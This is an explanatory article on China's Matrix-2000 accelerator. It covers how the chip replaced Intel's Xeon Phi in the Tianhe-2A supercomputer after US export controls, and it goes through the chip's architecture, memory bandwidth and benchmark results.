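# Matrix-2000: the Chinese accelerator that replaced Intel's Xeon Phi in the Tianhe-2A supercomputer

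## Tianhe-2 and the US refusal of Intel chips, 2013–2015

The Matrix-2000 is a 128-core accelerator chip from China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha. It replaced Intel's Xeon Phi chips in Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou, after the United States refused Intel a licence to supply more of them. Writers on export controls often discuss the case because the same machine ran first on the American chips and then on the Chinese ones, so the two can be compared.

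### How such a machine works, and how its speed is measured

A machine like Tianhe-2 consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, on a fast shared network. Each node has one or more host processors, which are ordinary server chips with a dozen or so powerful cores. They run the operating system and the parts of a program that have to happen in order. Each node also has accelerators, or coprocessors. An accelerator has many simple, fairly slow cores, each of which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. On suitable work, it does arithmetic several times as fast as a host processor, but programmers have to rewrite the computationally heavy loops of each program for it and make sure that the data reach it in time.

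Speeds are given in petaflops (10^15 floating-point operations per second) or teraflops (a thousandth of that), in 64-bit arithmetic unless stated otherwise. Peak performance is a theoretical figure, calculated by multiplying the number of cores by the operations each can finish per clock cycle and by the clock rate. Linpack performance is measured by timing the machine as it solves a very large dense system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the rate. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, uses the Linpack figure.

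Linpack scores are always below peak because cores spend part of the run waiting for data from memory or other nodes. Linpack is still an easy test, because solving dense equations lets a chip do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. On HPCG, a newer benchmark closer to everyday scientific programs, Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaflops in June 2014, about 1% of its peak.

NUDT answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. It is also a large teaching university, with about 2,000 teachers and 15,000 students according to *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application*, a 2015 slide deck by NUDT professor Yutong Lu. NUDT built China's first supercomputer in 1983 and Tianhe-1, the first Chinese machine to pass a petaflops, in 2009 (Lu, 2015). It was therefore both a branch of the military and the country's most experienced supercomputer group, and the later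 dispute was over which of the two the Americans thought they were supplying.

### Tianhe-2 as built

In a June 2013 press release, *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org*, Intel called Tianhe-2 the largest Intel-based system ever built (Tianhe is Chinese for Milky Way). The machine had 16,000 nodes, each with two Xeon host processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators of the generation Intel called Knights Corner, for a total of 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. The Chinese server maker Inspur delivered the first nodes in early April 2013, and NUDT finished assembling, debugging and benchmarking the whole system about eight weeks later. A national research programme, the province of Guangdong and the city of Guangzhou funded it.

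The June 2013 TOP500 list gives Tianhe-2 a theoretical peak of 54.9 petaflops and a Linpack result of 33.86 petaflops, at 17.8 megawatts. Each 12-core Xeon performs eight operations per core per cycle at 2.2 gigahertz, for a peak of 0.21 teraflops. Each 57-core Xeon Phi performs sixteen operations per core per cycle at 1.1 gigahertz, for a peak of 1.0 teraflops. Across the whole machine, the Xeons contribute 6.8 petaflops and the Xeon Phis 48.1. Because the accelerators supplied close to 88% of the theoretical peak, any plan to make Tianhe-2 much faster would have to include more or better accelerators.

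Tianhe-2 reached 62% of that peak on Linpack. An earlier run used only about nine tenths of the nodes. According to *Tianhe supercomputer petaflops title contender* (2013), that run took five hours on 14,336 nodes and filled 50 gigabytes of memory on each, enough for a matrix with about 9.5 million rows and columns. The full machine's result was nearly twice the 17.59 petaflops of Titan, the American system in second place. Tianhe-2 held first place on six lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2015.

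Alongside its American parts, Tianhe-2 used a network designed by NUDT, TH Express-2, and its service nodes ran on NUDT's own 16-core processor, the FT-1500. Intel's release lists the FT-1500 at 144 gigaflops (0.144 teraflops) for 65 watts, which is respectable next to the Xeon. In 2013, then, NUDT could already get a working many-core processor designed and made, but the one it had shown had only about a seventh of the performance of the Xeon Phi, which it would later have to replace.

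### The upgrade Intel was to supply

NUDT planned to double Tianhe-2's peak performance to about 100 petaflops, but sources differ on the hardware and the date. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* describes a plan to install Knights Landing, the more powerful next generation of Xeon Phi, and field the world's first machine above 100 petaflops in 2016. The trade publication The Next Platform also reports that Knights Landing cards were to add 45 petaflops, for a similar total. But TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), the opening of an article from the website VR World, says the machine was to reach 110 petaflops peak during 2015 with the same Intel processors and accelerators it already used.

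The evidence is stronger for Knights Landing as the plan for the finished upgrade. But Intel stopped shipping parts for these projects in August 2014 and did not put Knights Landing on general sale until 2016, so the halted shipments very likely contained the older generation, which fits the VR World version. NUDT may have wanted more of the old parts first and the new ones later. The licence application would settle the question, but nobody has published it.

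User demand is very unlikely to have been the only reason for doubling Tianhe-2's capacity. Sovereign Data's *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015) cites press reports that in June 2014 the machine had 120 clients, who were using 34% of its capacity.

### August 2014: Intel needs a licence

The US refused the chips in two steps, which many later accounts merge or put in the wrong order. The first step was private. In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce notified Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain projects with its customer Inspur. Intel's statement to The Register, in *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), called these "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects". Intel applied for the licence, and the department denied the application.

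The exact date of the denial is not public. Clark (2015), in *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, has it from Intel's spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, that it came "late last fall", so towards the end of 2014. (The first version of that article had the department telling Intel in August that it would approve the licence. The newspaper corrected this.)

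Mulloy was blunter with the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *Experts blast US for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) quotes him as saying that Intel stopped shipments as soon as the notice arrived and that the parts were off-the-shelf products sold worldwide. "We don't believe the license was necessary," he said. The measure was unusual because the chips were ordinary commercial goods, and the department required a licence because of where they were going and what it believed they would be used for. US export regulations allow the department to impose such a requirement by notifying a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will serve nuclear explosive work. The department has not said whether it used that provision here.

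### February 2015: the Entity List

The second step was public, but hardly anyone noticed it for seven weeks. On 18 February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). The End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, made the decision. It adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

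The US justified the refusal by stating that NUDT had used American "multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". "Nuclear explosive activities" is a broad regulatory term. Hsu (2015), in *U.S. Blacklisting of China's Supercomputers May Backfire*, pointed out that it could cover anything from research and development to testing. It would apply to simulating the ageing of a warhead as well as to designing a new bomb.

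The licence requirement covered all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which include practically any American product, software or technical information, however ordinary. None of the usual licence exceptions were available. The requirement applied whether a listed organisation was the buyer, intermediary, recipient or end user. The inclusion of end users mattered for Intel, which had never sold to the centres directly. Inspur was not on the list, as CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* noted, but a sale to Inspur for a machine in Guangzhou still needed a licence.

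The press misreported how the department would treat licence applications. Clark quoted a line from the notice that such licences are "usually subject to a policy of denial", and Xinhua repeated it, but that line describes the Entity List in general. The committee set case-by-case review for the four Chinese organisations. The presumption of denial applied to seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which the same rule listed for supporting the Haqqani Network and other extremist groups. On paper, the builders of a suspected nuclear-weapons computer therefore faced the more lenient policy. This made no difference to the Tianhe-2 upgrade, because the department had already reviewed that case and refused it.

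By Intel's own account, the supply of chips stopped in August 2014, so any estimate of how long China took to replace them should start from that date. Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who introduced the Linpack benchmark and helps compile the TOP500, gives a later date of February 2015 in a summary that appears in HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). Sovereign Data dates the end of Intel's shipments to April 2015, but that is only when the newspapers found out.

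### What evidence the government made public

The rule contains very little evidence to justify the listings. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted or may act against US security or foreign policy interests. The only facts in the rule are that NUDT built the two machines and used American parts to do it. Nobody disputed that, and Intel had put out a press release about it. The argument for listing depends on linking the supercomputers to nuclear weapons work, but the rule supports that link only with the words "are believed to be". The Register asked the committee why it had listed the four organisations and got no answer.

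The claim may still be true. Governments with nuclear weapons do simulate them on supercomputers, and NUDT, the military university that built Tianhe-2, had itself named government security applications among the machine's uses. A committee with intelligence to protect would have published just as little. The machine's designers said that it mostly did scientific work such as genome research, but that is equally hard to check from outside, and a weapons group could still have had a share of the time.

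The timing is harder to explain, because Tianhe-2's builder, chips and supplier had been public knowledge for fourteen months when the department wrote to Intel, and Tianhe-1A was older still. Either the government had learned something new about how the machines were used, or it had changed its mind about which exports to allow. Dongarra took the second view, telling Xinhua that Washington was "trying to stop the spread of high performance computer systems in China". No public document confirms or refutes his inference.

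### The response in China, and what stayed in the machine

China's industry ministry, Inspur and three of the four listed bodies didn't immediately respond to Clark's questions, and the Guangzhou centre had no comment. "We are not very clear on this situation," an employee there told CIO. Xinhua did comment, largely by citing American critics of the decision. In the summer of 2015, China introduced its own export licences for high-end supercomputer hardware, effective 15 August. Sovereign Data presents this as retaliation, though China's official reason was national security. The licences had little effect on the Americans because China sold few such machines abroad.

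Dongarra and Horst Simon, deputy director of the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, both expected the ban to speed up Chinese processor design. China's most important response came in July 2015, when NUDT announced its own accelerator for the upgrade. In 2016, in slides for a US Energy Department committee, Dongarra summed up the Chinese attitude since the listing as "Anything but from the US".

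The Entity List governs new exports and transfers, so Tianhe-2 could keep using the chips Intel had already delivered. It continued to top the TOP500 with all of them in place. The Knights Corner cards were still there in September 2017, when *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) reported that the Matrix-2000 would replace them. The Xeon host processors stayed even after that. The Next Platform spotted the same Xeon E5-2692 that had been in the machine since 2013 on a slide from NUDT's July 2015 presentation. NUDT therefore had to replace only the accelerator, which did most of the arithmetic.

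## From the 2015 design to the 2017 chip

### The announcement in Frankfurt

Yutong Lu presented NUDT's substitute for the Xeon Phi in July 2015 at the International Supercomputing Conference in Frankfurt. Her slides called it the "China Accelerator" and, more formally, the Matrix2000 GPDSP, short for general-purpose digital signal processor. Digital signal processors are chips built for long streams of repetitive arithmetic, such as that needed to clean up a radar signal.

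Lu promised a chip that would reach about 2.4 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 4.8 in 32-bit, while running at 1 gigahertz and drawing about 200 watts. It would have 32 to 64 gigabytes of "high-bandwidth memory" and connect to its host processor through PCI Express 3.0, the usual connection for add-in cards. Its support for 64-bit numbers was surprising for a DSP. The Next Platform's account of the talk explained that DSPs had made little headway in supercomputers, largely because they stopped at 32 bits.

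According to that account, each core had a scalar unit, which handles single numbers and the program's decisions, and a vector unit, which handles rows of numbers. The cores used very long instruction words (VLIW). The compiler works out in advance which operations can run at the same time and packs them into one instruction, so the chip needs no circuitry to find them. The vector unit also had its own memory. In chips of this kind, the program usually has to copy data into that memory explicitly, whereas an ordinary processor's cache fills automatically. A DSP can therefore use more of its transistors and power for arithmetic, but compiler writers and programmers have more work to do. Lu's diagram showed six blocks of cores, which she called supernodes, and an on-chip network was to connect them at 4 terabytes per second.

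NUDT had planned to finish the upgrade by the end of 2015 but now expected to finish in 2016. Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer*, an interview with Lu from the same month, puts the delay at about a year. Intel had already delivered enough Xeon host processors for the larger machine. Lu also said the Chinese side learned of the embargo when Intel stopped its technical support, around the end of September 2014. The nine or ten months since then were too short to design a chip like this from scratch. According to the interview, NUDT had developed its own DSP and was adapting it for Tianhe-2.

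### NUDT's earlier signal processors

Lu told the Frankfurt audience that NUDT had worked on DSPs for years, and the university's publications confirm this. *“银河飞腾”高性能数字信号处理器研究进展*, a Chinese survey of its YHFT series of DSPs, describes a 2004 chip that already used very long instruction words and did floating-point arithmetic. It ran at 238 megahertz and peaked at 1.4 gigaflops. The 2015 accelerator was supposed to reach about 1,700 times that peak.

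*FT-Matrix* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed a closer relative some months before the Frankfurt talk. It was a signal processor with a scalar unit, a vector unit and a vector memory, the same components that Lu listed. Its scalar and vector units could work in close step or more independently, depending on the program. Chen and colleagues were still writing about signal processing at that stage, and the move to scientific computing appears in patents. One, *Universal computing digital signal processor*, covers a chip that keeps the low power consumption of an embedded DSP but also supports general scientific calculation. Chen and several of the same co-authors cited it in a patent of 10 June 2015 on the memory system of a "GPDSP", a month before Lu used that term in public. Another, *Scientific computation-oriented high performance DMA (Direct Memory Access) part in GPDSP*, covers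 an engine for moving blocks of data around such a chip, a type of engine Lu had mentioned in her talk.

NUDT also had reasons to design DSPs that were unrelated to Tianhe-2. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* suggested that the work had begun in military systems, since radar and remote sensing rely on such chips. A later NUDT paper, *面向飞腾迈创DSP的自主软件栈设计* ("Design of independent software stack of FT-Matrix DSP"), gives the broader motive of ending China's dependence on foreign DSPs in key fields. The paper also explains that the team had to write the compilers and tools itself, because FT-Matrix chips use NUDT's own instruction set and can't run existing software.

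### The chip shown in Guangzhou

NUDT disclosed the finished chip in September 2017 at a supercomputing forum in Guangzhou. Jack Dongarra, who attended, gave the fullest description in a report that HPCwire quotes at length.

The Matrix-2000 has 128 identical cores running at 1.2 gigahertz. They are RISC (reduced instruction set) cores, which use simple, regular instructions. Each core executes its instructions in order, in a pipeline of 8 to 12 stages, so an instruction that has to wait for data delays those behind it. Each core has two 256-bit vector units, each of which handles four 64-bit numbers at a time. A combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, so a core can perform 16 operations per cycle.

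Each cluster has four cores, a shared cache, a router and a directory control unit, which tracks the copies of data in the various caches. Eight clusters in a four-by-two grid make a supernode of 32 cores. Within a supernode, the hardware keeps the caches coherent, meaning that when one core changes a value, the others can't keep using an old copy.

The chip consists of four supernodes. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* lists three links on each, one to each of the others, with a bandwidth of 25.6 gigabytes per second and a round trip of about 20 nanoseconds. The links do not provide full cache coherence, so a program that runs on several supernodes has to move data between them explicitly. This is preferably done by direct memory access, which copies blocks of data without occupying the cores and reaches 93.8% of the links' rated bandwidth.

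Each supernode's own two memory channels together carry 38.4 gigabytes per second. Data from a neighbouring supernode therefore arrive at two thirds of that speed at best, so a programmer does well to treat the chip as four 32-core processors. NUDT's own programmers did much the same. In *MOCL*, a paper on programming software for the Matrix-2000, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2018) split each job into 32 threads, one for each core of a supernode.

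The chip as a whole has eight channels of DDR4-2400, ordinary server memory, and a sixteen-lane PCI Express 3.0 connection to the host. It uses up to about 240 watts. It supports 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic but not the 16-bit arithmetic that Nvidia and others were then adding for machine learning.

### Peak arithmetic and memory balance

The peak follows directly from the layout:

4 supernodes × 32 cores × 16 operations per cycle × 1.2 GHz = 2,457.6 gigaflops, or 2.4576 teraflops.

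That is the figure Lu had promised, though at 240 watts instead of 200. NUDT fell short of the plan on memory. Zhang and colleagues give 128 gigabytes of DDR4 for each pair of accelerators, so each chip has 64, the top of Lu's range, but it isn't high-bandwidth memory. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributed this to the difficulty and expense of making high-bandwidth memory, and noted that even Nvidia's newest accelerator had only 16 gigabytes of it.

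Each DDR4 channel transfers 8 bytes at a time, 2,400 million times a second, so eight channels carry 153.6 gigabytes per second. Dividing this by the chip's peak rate gives 0.0625 bytes per operation. A 64-bit number is 8 bytes, so the chip can perform 128 operations in the time it takes to fetch one from memory. Programs that perform fewer operations per number fetched will leave the vector units partly idle.

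The measured imbalance is worse. insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017) collected figures that Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputer designer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, posted from the Guangzhou forum. The chip achieved 2.2 teraflops, about 90% of its peak, but only 96 gigabytes per second on STREAM, the standard test of memory bandwidth. That is 23 operations per byte, or more than 180 per 8-byte number.

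A simple loop might multiply one long array by a constant, add a second array and store the result in a third. For each element, it does two operations and moves 24 bytes. At 96 gigabytes per second, the chip processes 4 billion elements a second, which is 8 gigaflops, or 0.3% of its peak. Linpack is at the other extreme, and most scientific programs fall between the two.

### How it compares with the Xeon Phi

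The table compares the Matrix-2000 with the Knights Corner card it replaced and two versions of Knights Landing, using Intel's specifications. The peak for the Knights Landing card follows from the three rows above it.

| | Matrix-2000 | Knights Corner card (31S1P) | Knights Landing card (7220P) | Knights Landing processor (7250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 128 | 57 | 68 | 68 |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
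| Operations per core per cycle | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Peak (teraflops) | 2.46 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 3.05 |
| Fastest off-chip memory (GB) | 64 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Bandwidth of that memory (GB/s) | 153.6 | 320 | over 400 | over 400 |
| Bytes per operation | 0.06 | 0.32 | about 0.15 | about 0.13 |
| Power (watts) | 240 | 270 | 275 | 215 |

Dongarra wrote that the Matrix-2000 offers "about the same level of performance" as Knights Landing, but WikiChip calls it "not nearly as powerful".

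Dongarra is closer to the truth on arithmetic performance. The Chinese chip has 81% of the 7250's peak, and the real gap is smaller because Intel's processor lowers its clock by 200 megahertz for heavy vector code, which reduces its peak to roughly 2.6 teraflops. Tianhe-2 used accelerator cards, so the Knights Landing card is the fairer comparison, and the two differ by 6%. The only figures WikiChip gives near its "not nearly" verdict are totals for the whole machine, 94.97 petaflops against a planned 110, and that 14% shortfall is too small to justify the phrase.

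On memory bandwidth, though, WikiChip is right about Knights Landing but too favorable to the Matrix-2000 in the comparison with Knights Corner. Knights Landing has more than two and a half times the bandwidth of the Matrix-2000, and even the older Knights Corner card, which WikiChip ranks below the Chinese chip, has twice the nominal bandwidth. A program limited by memory bandwidth could therefore have run more slowly on the Matrix-2000 than on the Knights Corner card it replaced. The Xeon Phi also handled memory delays better, because each of its cores could switch among four threads, while WikiChip lists one thread per core for the Matrix-2000.

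The Matrix-2000 had 64 gigabytes of memory to Knights Corner's 8, so it could hold much larger problems without fetching data from the host. The PCI Express connection to the host carries only about 16 gigabytes per second in each direction. The Matrix-2000 also looks more power-efficient, at 10 gigaflops per watt against 3.7, but the comparison slightly favors it because Dongarra's figure of 240 watts appears to cover the chip alone, while Intel's figures for its cards include the memory.

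Knights Landing could also run without a host processor, as TOP500 pointed out, but this mattered little in Guangzhou because Tianhe-2 already had its Xeons. Intel never put the card version on general sale and had dropped it by August 2017, a month before NUDT showed its own replacement. Almost nobody got the card that NUDT had supposedly lost, though an order for tens of thousands might have changed Intel's mind.

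### Is it a DSP?

The 2017 chip shares its name with the 2015 design, and in September 2017 Feldman still described it as a DSP-type chip adjusted for more general computation. But the hardware that Dongarra and NUDT's own programmers describe doesn't look like a DSP. It has general-purpose cores with coherent caches. Each chip runs a lightweight version of Linux and supports POSIX threads, the standard way to run parallel tasks on Unix-like systems. Zhang and colleagues say their compiler's design therefore resembles that of compilers for ordinary multi-core processors. They describe no long instruction words or separate vector memory in the architecture.

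Lu's 2015 design would have needed about 2,400 operations per cycle to reach 2.4 teraflops at 1 gigahertz. The 2017 chip does 2,048 and makes up the difference with a faster clock. It has four supernodes instead of six, and it replaces the 4-terabyte-per-second network with six links that have a combined bandwidth of about 0.15 terabytes per second. The processor itself seems to be a different design, though Dongarra's statement that NUDT had realised most of what was on Lu's 2015 slide is fair for the speed and the connection to the host.

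The Next Platform wondered whether the DSP label had been a ruse, since a military university was involved. That seems unlikely, because NUDT had been publishing on DSPs since long before the embargo, and its later MT-3000 closely matches what Lu described in Frankfurt. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) calls the MT-3000 a DSP and lists very long instruction words, scalar and vector units and a dedicated vector memory. The chip's accelerator cores run no operating system, according to *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (2022).

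NUDT most likely had two designs, put the more conventional one into Tianhe-2A and kept the name. Knights Corner also had simple in-order cores with wide vector units and coherent caches, so programs written for it would have needed less rework on the more conventional design than on a true DSP. Nobody at NUDT has confirmed a switch.

NUDT's long experience with DSPs gave it less of a head start, if any, than the 2015 talk implied. Matsuoka reported that the chip took "2+ years" from design to finished board, and Dongarra also estimated about two years. Counting back from September 2017, design work began in the summer of 2015 or somewhat earlier. WikiChip says that NUDT was planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban, but the earlier papers and patents support that only for the DSP.

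Matsuoka also passed on a rumour that the cores were based on ARM, a British processor design that many companies license, with NUDT's own 256-bit vector instructions added. In April 2016, VR World had already reported that 64-core ARM chips from the Chinese company Phytium had replaced the Xeon Phis in Tianhe-2, a story reposted by the Chilean computing laboratory NLHPC (2016). The story was wrong, as the Xeon Phis were still there more than a year later. A year after the VR World report, in a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory briefing titled *Update on International HPC Activities (mostly Asia)*, Shalf (2017) listed an ARM-based accelerator for NUDT's next machine but marked it as a guess.

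Some circumstantial evidence supports the rumour. *Characterizing Scalability of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplications on Phytium FT-2000+ Many-cores* (2019) describes an ARM chip in which four cores share a cache and directory control units connect the larger groups, much as in a Matrix-2000 supernode. NUDT and Phytium may well have drawn on the same network design. But such a network can connect cores with any instruction set, and the two chips' cores differ. Phytium's peak figure implies four operations per core per cycle, compared with sixteen for the Matrix-2000. Zhang and colleagues refer only to "Matrix-2000 instructions", and no instruction set has been published, so the ARM rumour remains unconfirmed.

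### Where the chip was made

Dongarra told HPCwire, "They claim it was fabbed in China," and added that NUDT did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. WikiChip repeats the claim and describes the process as leading-edge, but does not name the process or the factory.

In April 2017 Shalf said that China's most advanced domestic process was 28 nanometres and that a 14-nanometre plant was planned near Shanghai for 2018. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which generally fit more transistors on a chip and use less power. If NUDT's claim is true, the Matrix-2000 was probably a 28-nanometre chip, at least one generation behind Intel's 22-nanometre Knights Corner and further behind its 14-nanometre Knights Landing.

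The chip's efficiency gives some reason to doubt that it was made on a 28-nanometre process, because 10 gigaflops per watt is much closer to Knights Landing's figure than to Knights Corner's. It doesn't rule out 28 nanometres, though, because simple cores at a low clock rate can make up for a good deal of lag in manufacturing. Shalf's figures for the Chinese processor in Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, come to about 8 gigaflops per watt, and his estimates of that processor's chip area assume 28 nanometres.

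The size of the order would also have helped a Chinese factory. With two accelerators in each of its 17,792 nodes, the upgraded machine needed 35,584 working chips plus spares. Matsuoka mentioned 80,000 chips for the upgrade but did not explain what that number included. On a state project of that size, NUDT could have discarded a large share of the chips as faulty and still finished the machine, which a company selling accelerators at a profit could not have done. A foreign factory would have left NUDT dependent on a supplier that Washington could pressure. It is not known where the chip was made, so it is also unclear how independent of foreign suppliers the replacement was.

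## The upgraded machine and its measured performance, 2017–2018

### What NUDT changed

When NUDT disclosed the Matrix-2000 in September 2017, it had converted about a quarter of the machine and expected to finish by November, according to Dongarra's report in HPCwire. Each node of the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, has two 12-core Xeons, as before, and two Matrix-2000 chips instead of three Xeon Phis. NUDT also increased the number of nodes from 16,000 to 17,792, though the total number of accelerators fell from 48,000 to 35,584. Peak performance per node rose by 56%, and the extra nodes accounted for the rest of the increase in the machine's peak performance.

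Memory per node increased from about 88 gigabytes to 192. All of the extra memory went to the accelerators, whose share rose from 24 gigabytes to 128.

NUDT also improved its own network. The Next Platform, citing slides by Kai Lu, another NUDT professor, reported that each port now carried 112 gigabits per second instead of 80 and that the delay per hop had fallen from 1.57 microseconds to 1. File storage grew from 12.4 to 19 petabytes and became about twice as fast. The machine filled 199 racks, 139 of them with compute nodes.

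NUDT missed the November date, at least for the TOP500, which still listed the machine with its Xeon Phis that month. The upgraded version first appeared on the list in June 2018, three years and ten months after Intel stopped shipping parts. The hardware may have been ready somewhat earlier, since *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (孙, 袁 and colleagues, 2018), a ranking of China's fastest computers, gives 2017 as the year of installation.

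### The June 2018 result

TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) ranks Tianhe-2A fourth, with 61.44 petaflops on Linpack. That is 81% more than the Xeon Phi version achieved, for less than 4% more power. It still dropped two places because two new American machines, Summit and Sierra, overtook it. The last two rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | Tianhe-2 (2013) | Tianhe-2A | Cori | Sunway TaihuLight | Summit |
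|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (petaflops) | 33.86 | 61.44 | 14.01 | 93.01 | 122.30 |
| Peak (petaflops) | 54.90 | 100.68 | 27.88 | 125.44 | 187.66 |
| Power (megawatts) | 17.81 | 18.48 | 3.94 | 15.37 | 8.81 |
| Linpack as share of peak | 62% | 61% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Linpack gigaflops per watt | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 13.9 |

In 2017 Feldman thought Tianhe-2A would probably reach 70 to 80 petaflops at most, and it fell well short of that. But 61% of peak is ordinary for a machine that pairs host processors with accelerators. Sierra reached 60%, and ABCI, a new Japanese machine with Nvidia accelerators, reached 61%. NUDT had replaced an established Intel product with a first-generation chip and new software, with almost no drop in the percentage of peak achieved.

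Power efficiency improved by about 1.7 times, less than early reports implied. It rose from 3.1 to 5.3 gigaflops per watt based on peak performance, and from 1.9 to 3.3 based on Linpack. The Next Platform gave 1.9 for the old machine and 5.3 for the new one, nearly a threefold increase, but the first figure came from a Linpack result and the second from dividing the announced peak by 18 megawatts. Feldman also used the peak-based figure to predict a place around 20th on the Green500. That prediction was too optimistic because the list ranks machines by Linpack gigaflops per watt.

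### Comparison with a Knights Landing machine

Cori, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used Knights Landing, the generation of Xeon Phi that NUDT had probably wanted. Cori reached a lower share of its peak performance than Tianhe-2A but did slightly more work per watt, though neither difference is good evidence about the two chips.

Cori also had some ordinary Xeon nodes, but its listed core count is exactly that of 9,152 Knights Landing processors. Its listed peak is for all of them running at 1.4 gigahertz. On heavy vector code they run at about 1.2 gigahertz. At that speed, Cori's peak would be 23.9 petaflops and its Linpack result 59% of that, which removes most of the gap. Tianhe-2A also has to power 35,584 Xeons that supply less than a tenth of its peak, whereas Knights Landing needs no host processor.

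Dividing the Linpack results by the number of chips is more informative. Cori got 1.53 teraflops from each Knights Landing, and Tianhe-2A got 1.73 from each pair of one Matrix-2000 and one Xeon. Even if every Xeon had delivered its full peak of 0.21 teraflops, the Matrix-2000 would have contributed 1.52. Dongarra's view that the two chips perform at about the same level therefore holds for Linpack on whole machines. NUDT achieved this with almost four times as many accelerators, which makes it harder to keep them all busy.

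Tuning also affects these scores. Trinity, the other Knights Landing machine in the June 2018 top ten, reached only 32% of its peak. A later list from the HPCG benchmark project shows Trinity at 20.2 petaflops on Linpack, up from 14.1, with practically the same number of cores.

### Why the listed peak is higher than the announced one

NUDT announced a peak of 94.97 petaflops in 2017, but the TOP500 listed 100.68 in 2018 for the same 4,981,760 cores. The announced figure is easy to reproduce from the peaks of the Matrix-2000 and the Xeon:

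35,584 × (2.4576 + 0.2112) teraflops = 94.97 petaflops.

To reach 100.68 petaflops with the same Xeons, each Matrix-2000 would need a peak of 2.62 teraflops. At 2,048 operations per cycle, that would require a clock rate of about 1.28 gigahertz instead of 1.2. No source reports such a clock rate.

NUDT most likely ran the accelerators a little faster for the Linpack test than it had planned in 2017. The power figure is slightly higher than the announced 18 megawatts, which fits this explanation, but the difference is too small to prove it. The other possible explanations fit worse. The Xeons would have to run at almost 3.9 gigahertz instead of 2.2 to account for the difference in performance. Extra nodes would have changed the core count, but 孙 and colleagues list 427,008 processor cores, which is exactly 24 for each of the 17,792 nodes.

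NUDT's later publications don't settle the matter. *Large-Scale Heterogeneous Computing for 3D Deterministic Particle Transport on Tianhe-2A Supercomputer*, a 2021 paper from the university by Li, Liu and colleagues, gives both the 1.2-gigahertz clock and the 100.68-petaflops peak without noting that they conflict. If the chips did run at 1.2 gigahertz, Tianhe-2A reached 65% of its true peak.

### No published HPCG result

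HPCG, the benchmark on which the old machine reached about 1% of its peak, is much harder than Linpack for a chip with little memory bandwidth. It solves a system of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, so a processor does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory.

As far as the public lists show, NUDT never submitted an HPCG result for the upgraded machine. The Xeon Phi version was still second in November 2017, with 0.58 petaflops (TOP500, 2017), but had dropped out of the top ten by the following June. TOP500's *HPCG* (2018) lists Cori in tenth place with 0.36 petaflops, so any higher result from the upgraded machine would have made the top ten. For the first time, the top five included no Chinese machine (HPCG, 2018). A full list of 160 results from about the end of 2019 includes only one NUDT machine, a smaller Tianhe-2 in Lvliang that still used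 Xeon Phis.

A rough calculation suggests that the upgraded machine's HPCG score might have been embarrassingly low. The old machine's 48,000 Xeon Phis had a combined nominal memory bandwidth of 15.4 petabytes per second, while the 35,584 Matrix-2000s have 5.5. Cori's HPCG result works out to 39 gigaflops per Knights Landing chip, and each chip has over 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. If HPCG performance is proportional to bandwidth, a Matrix-2000, with its measured 96 gigabytes per second, would reach about 9 gigaflops. All 35,584 would total about a third of a petaflops, plus whatever the Xeons added.

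This estimate ignores caches, the network and the quality of the software. Still, the upgrade may well have made the machine slower at this kind of work, even though its Linpack result nearly doubled. That would have been a good reason not to submit a score, although NUDT may not have run the test.

### The software NUDT had to write

According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2018), 98 machines on the June 2018 TOP500 list used Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) as accelerators. Only Tianhe-2A used the Matrix-2000, so nobody outside NUDT had much reason to write software for the chip.

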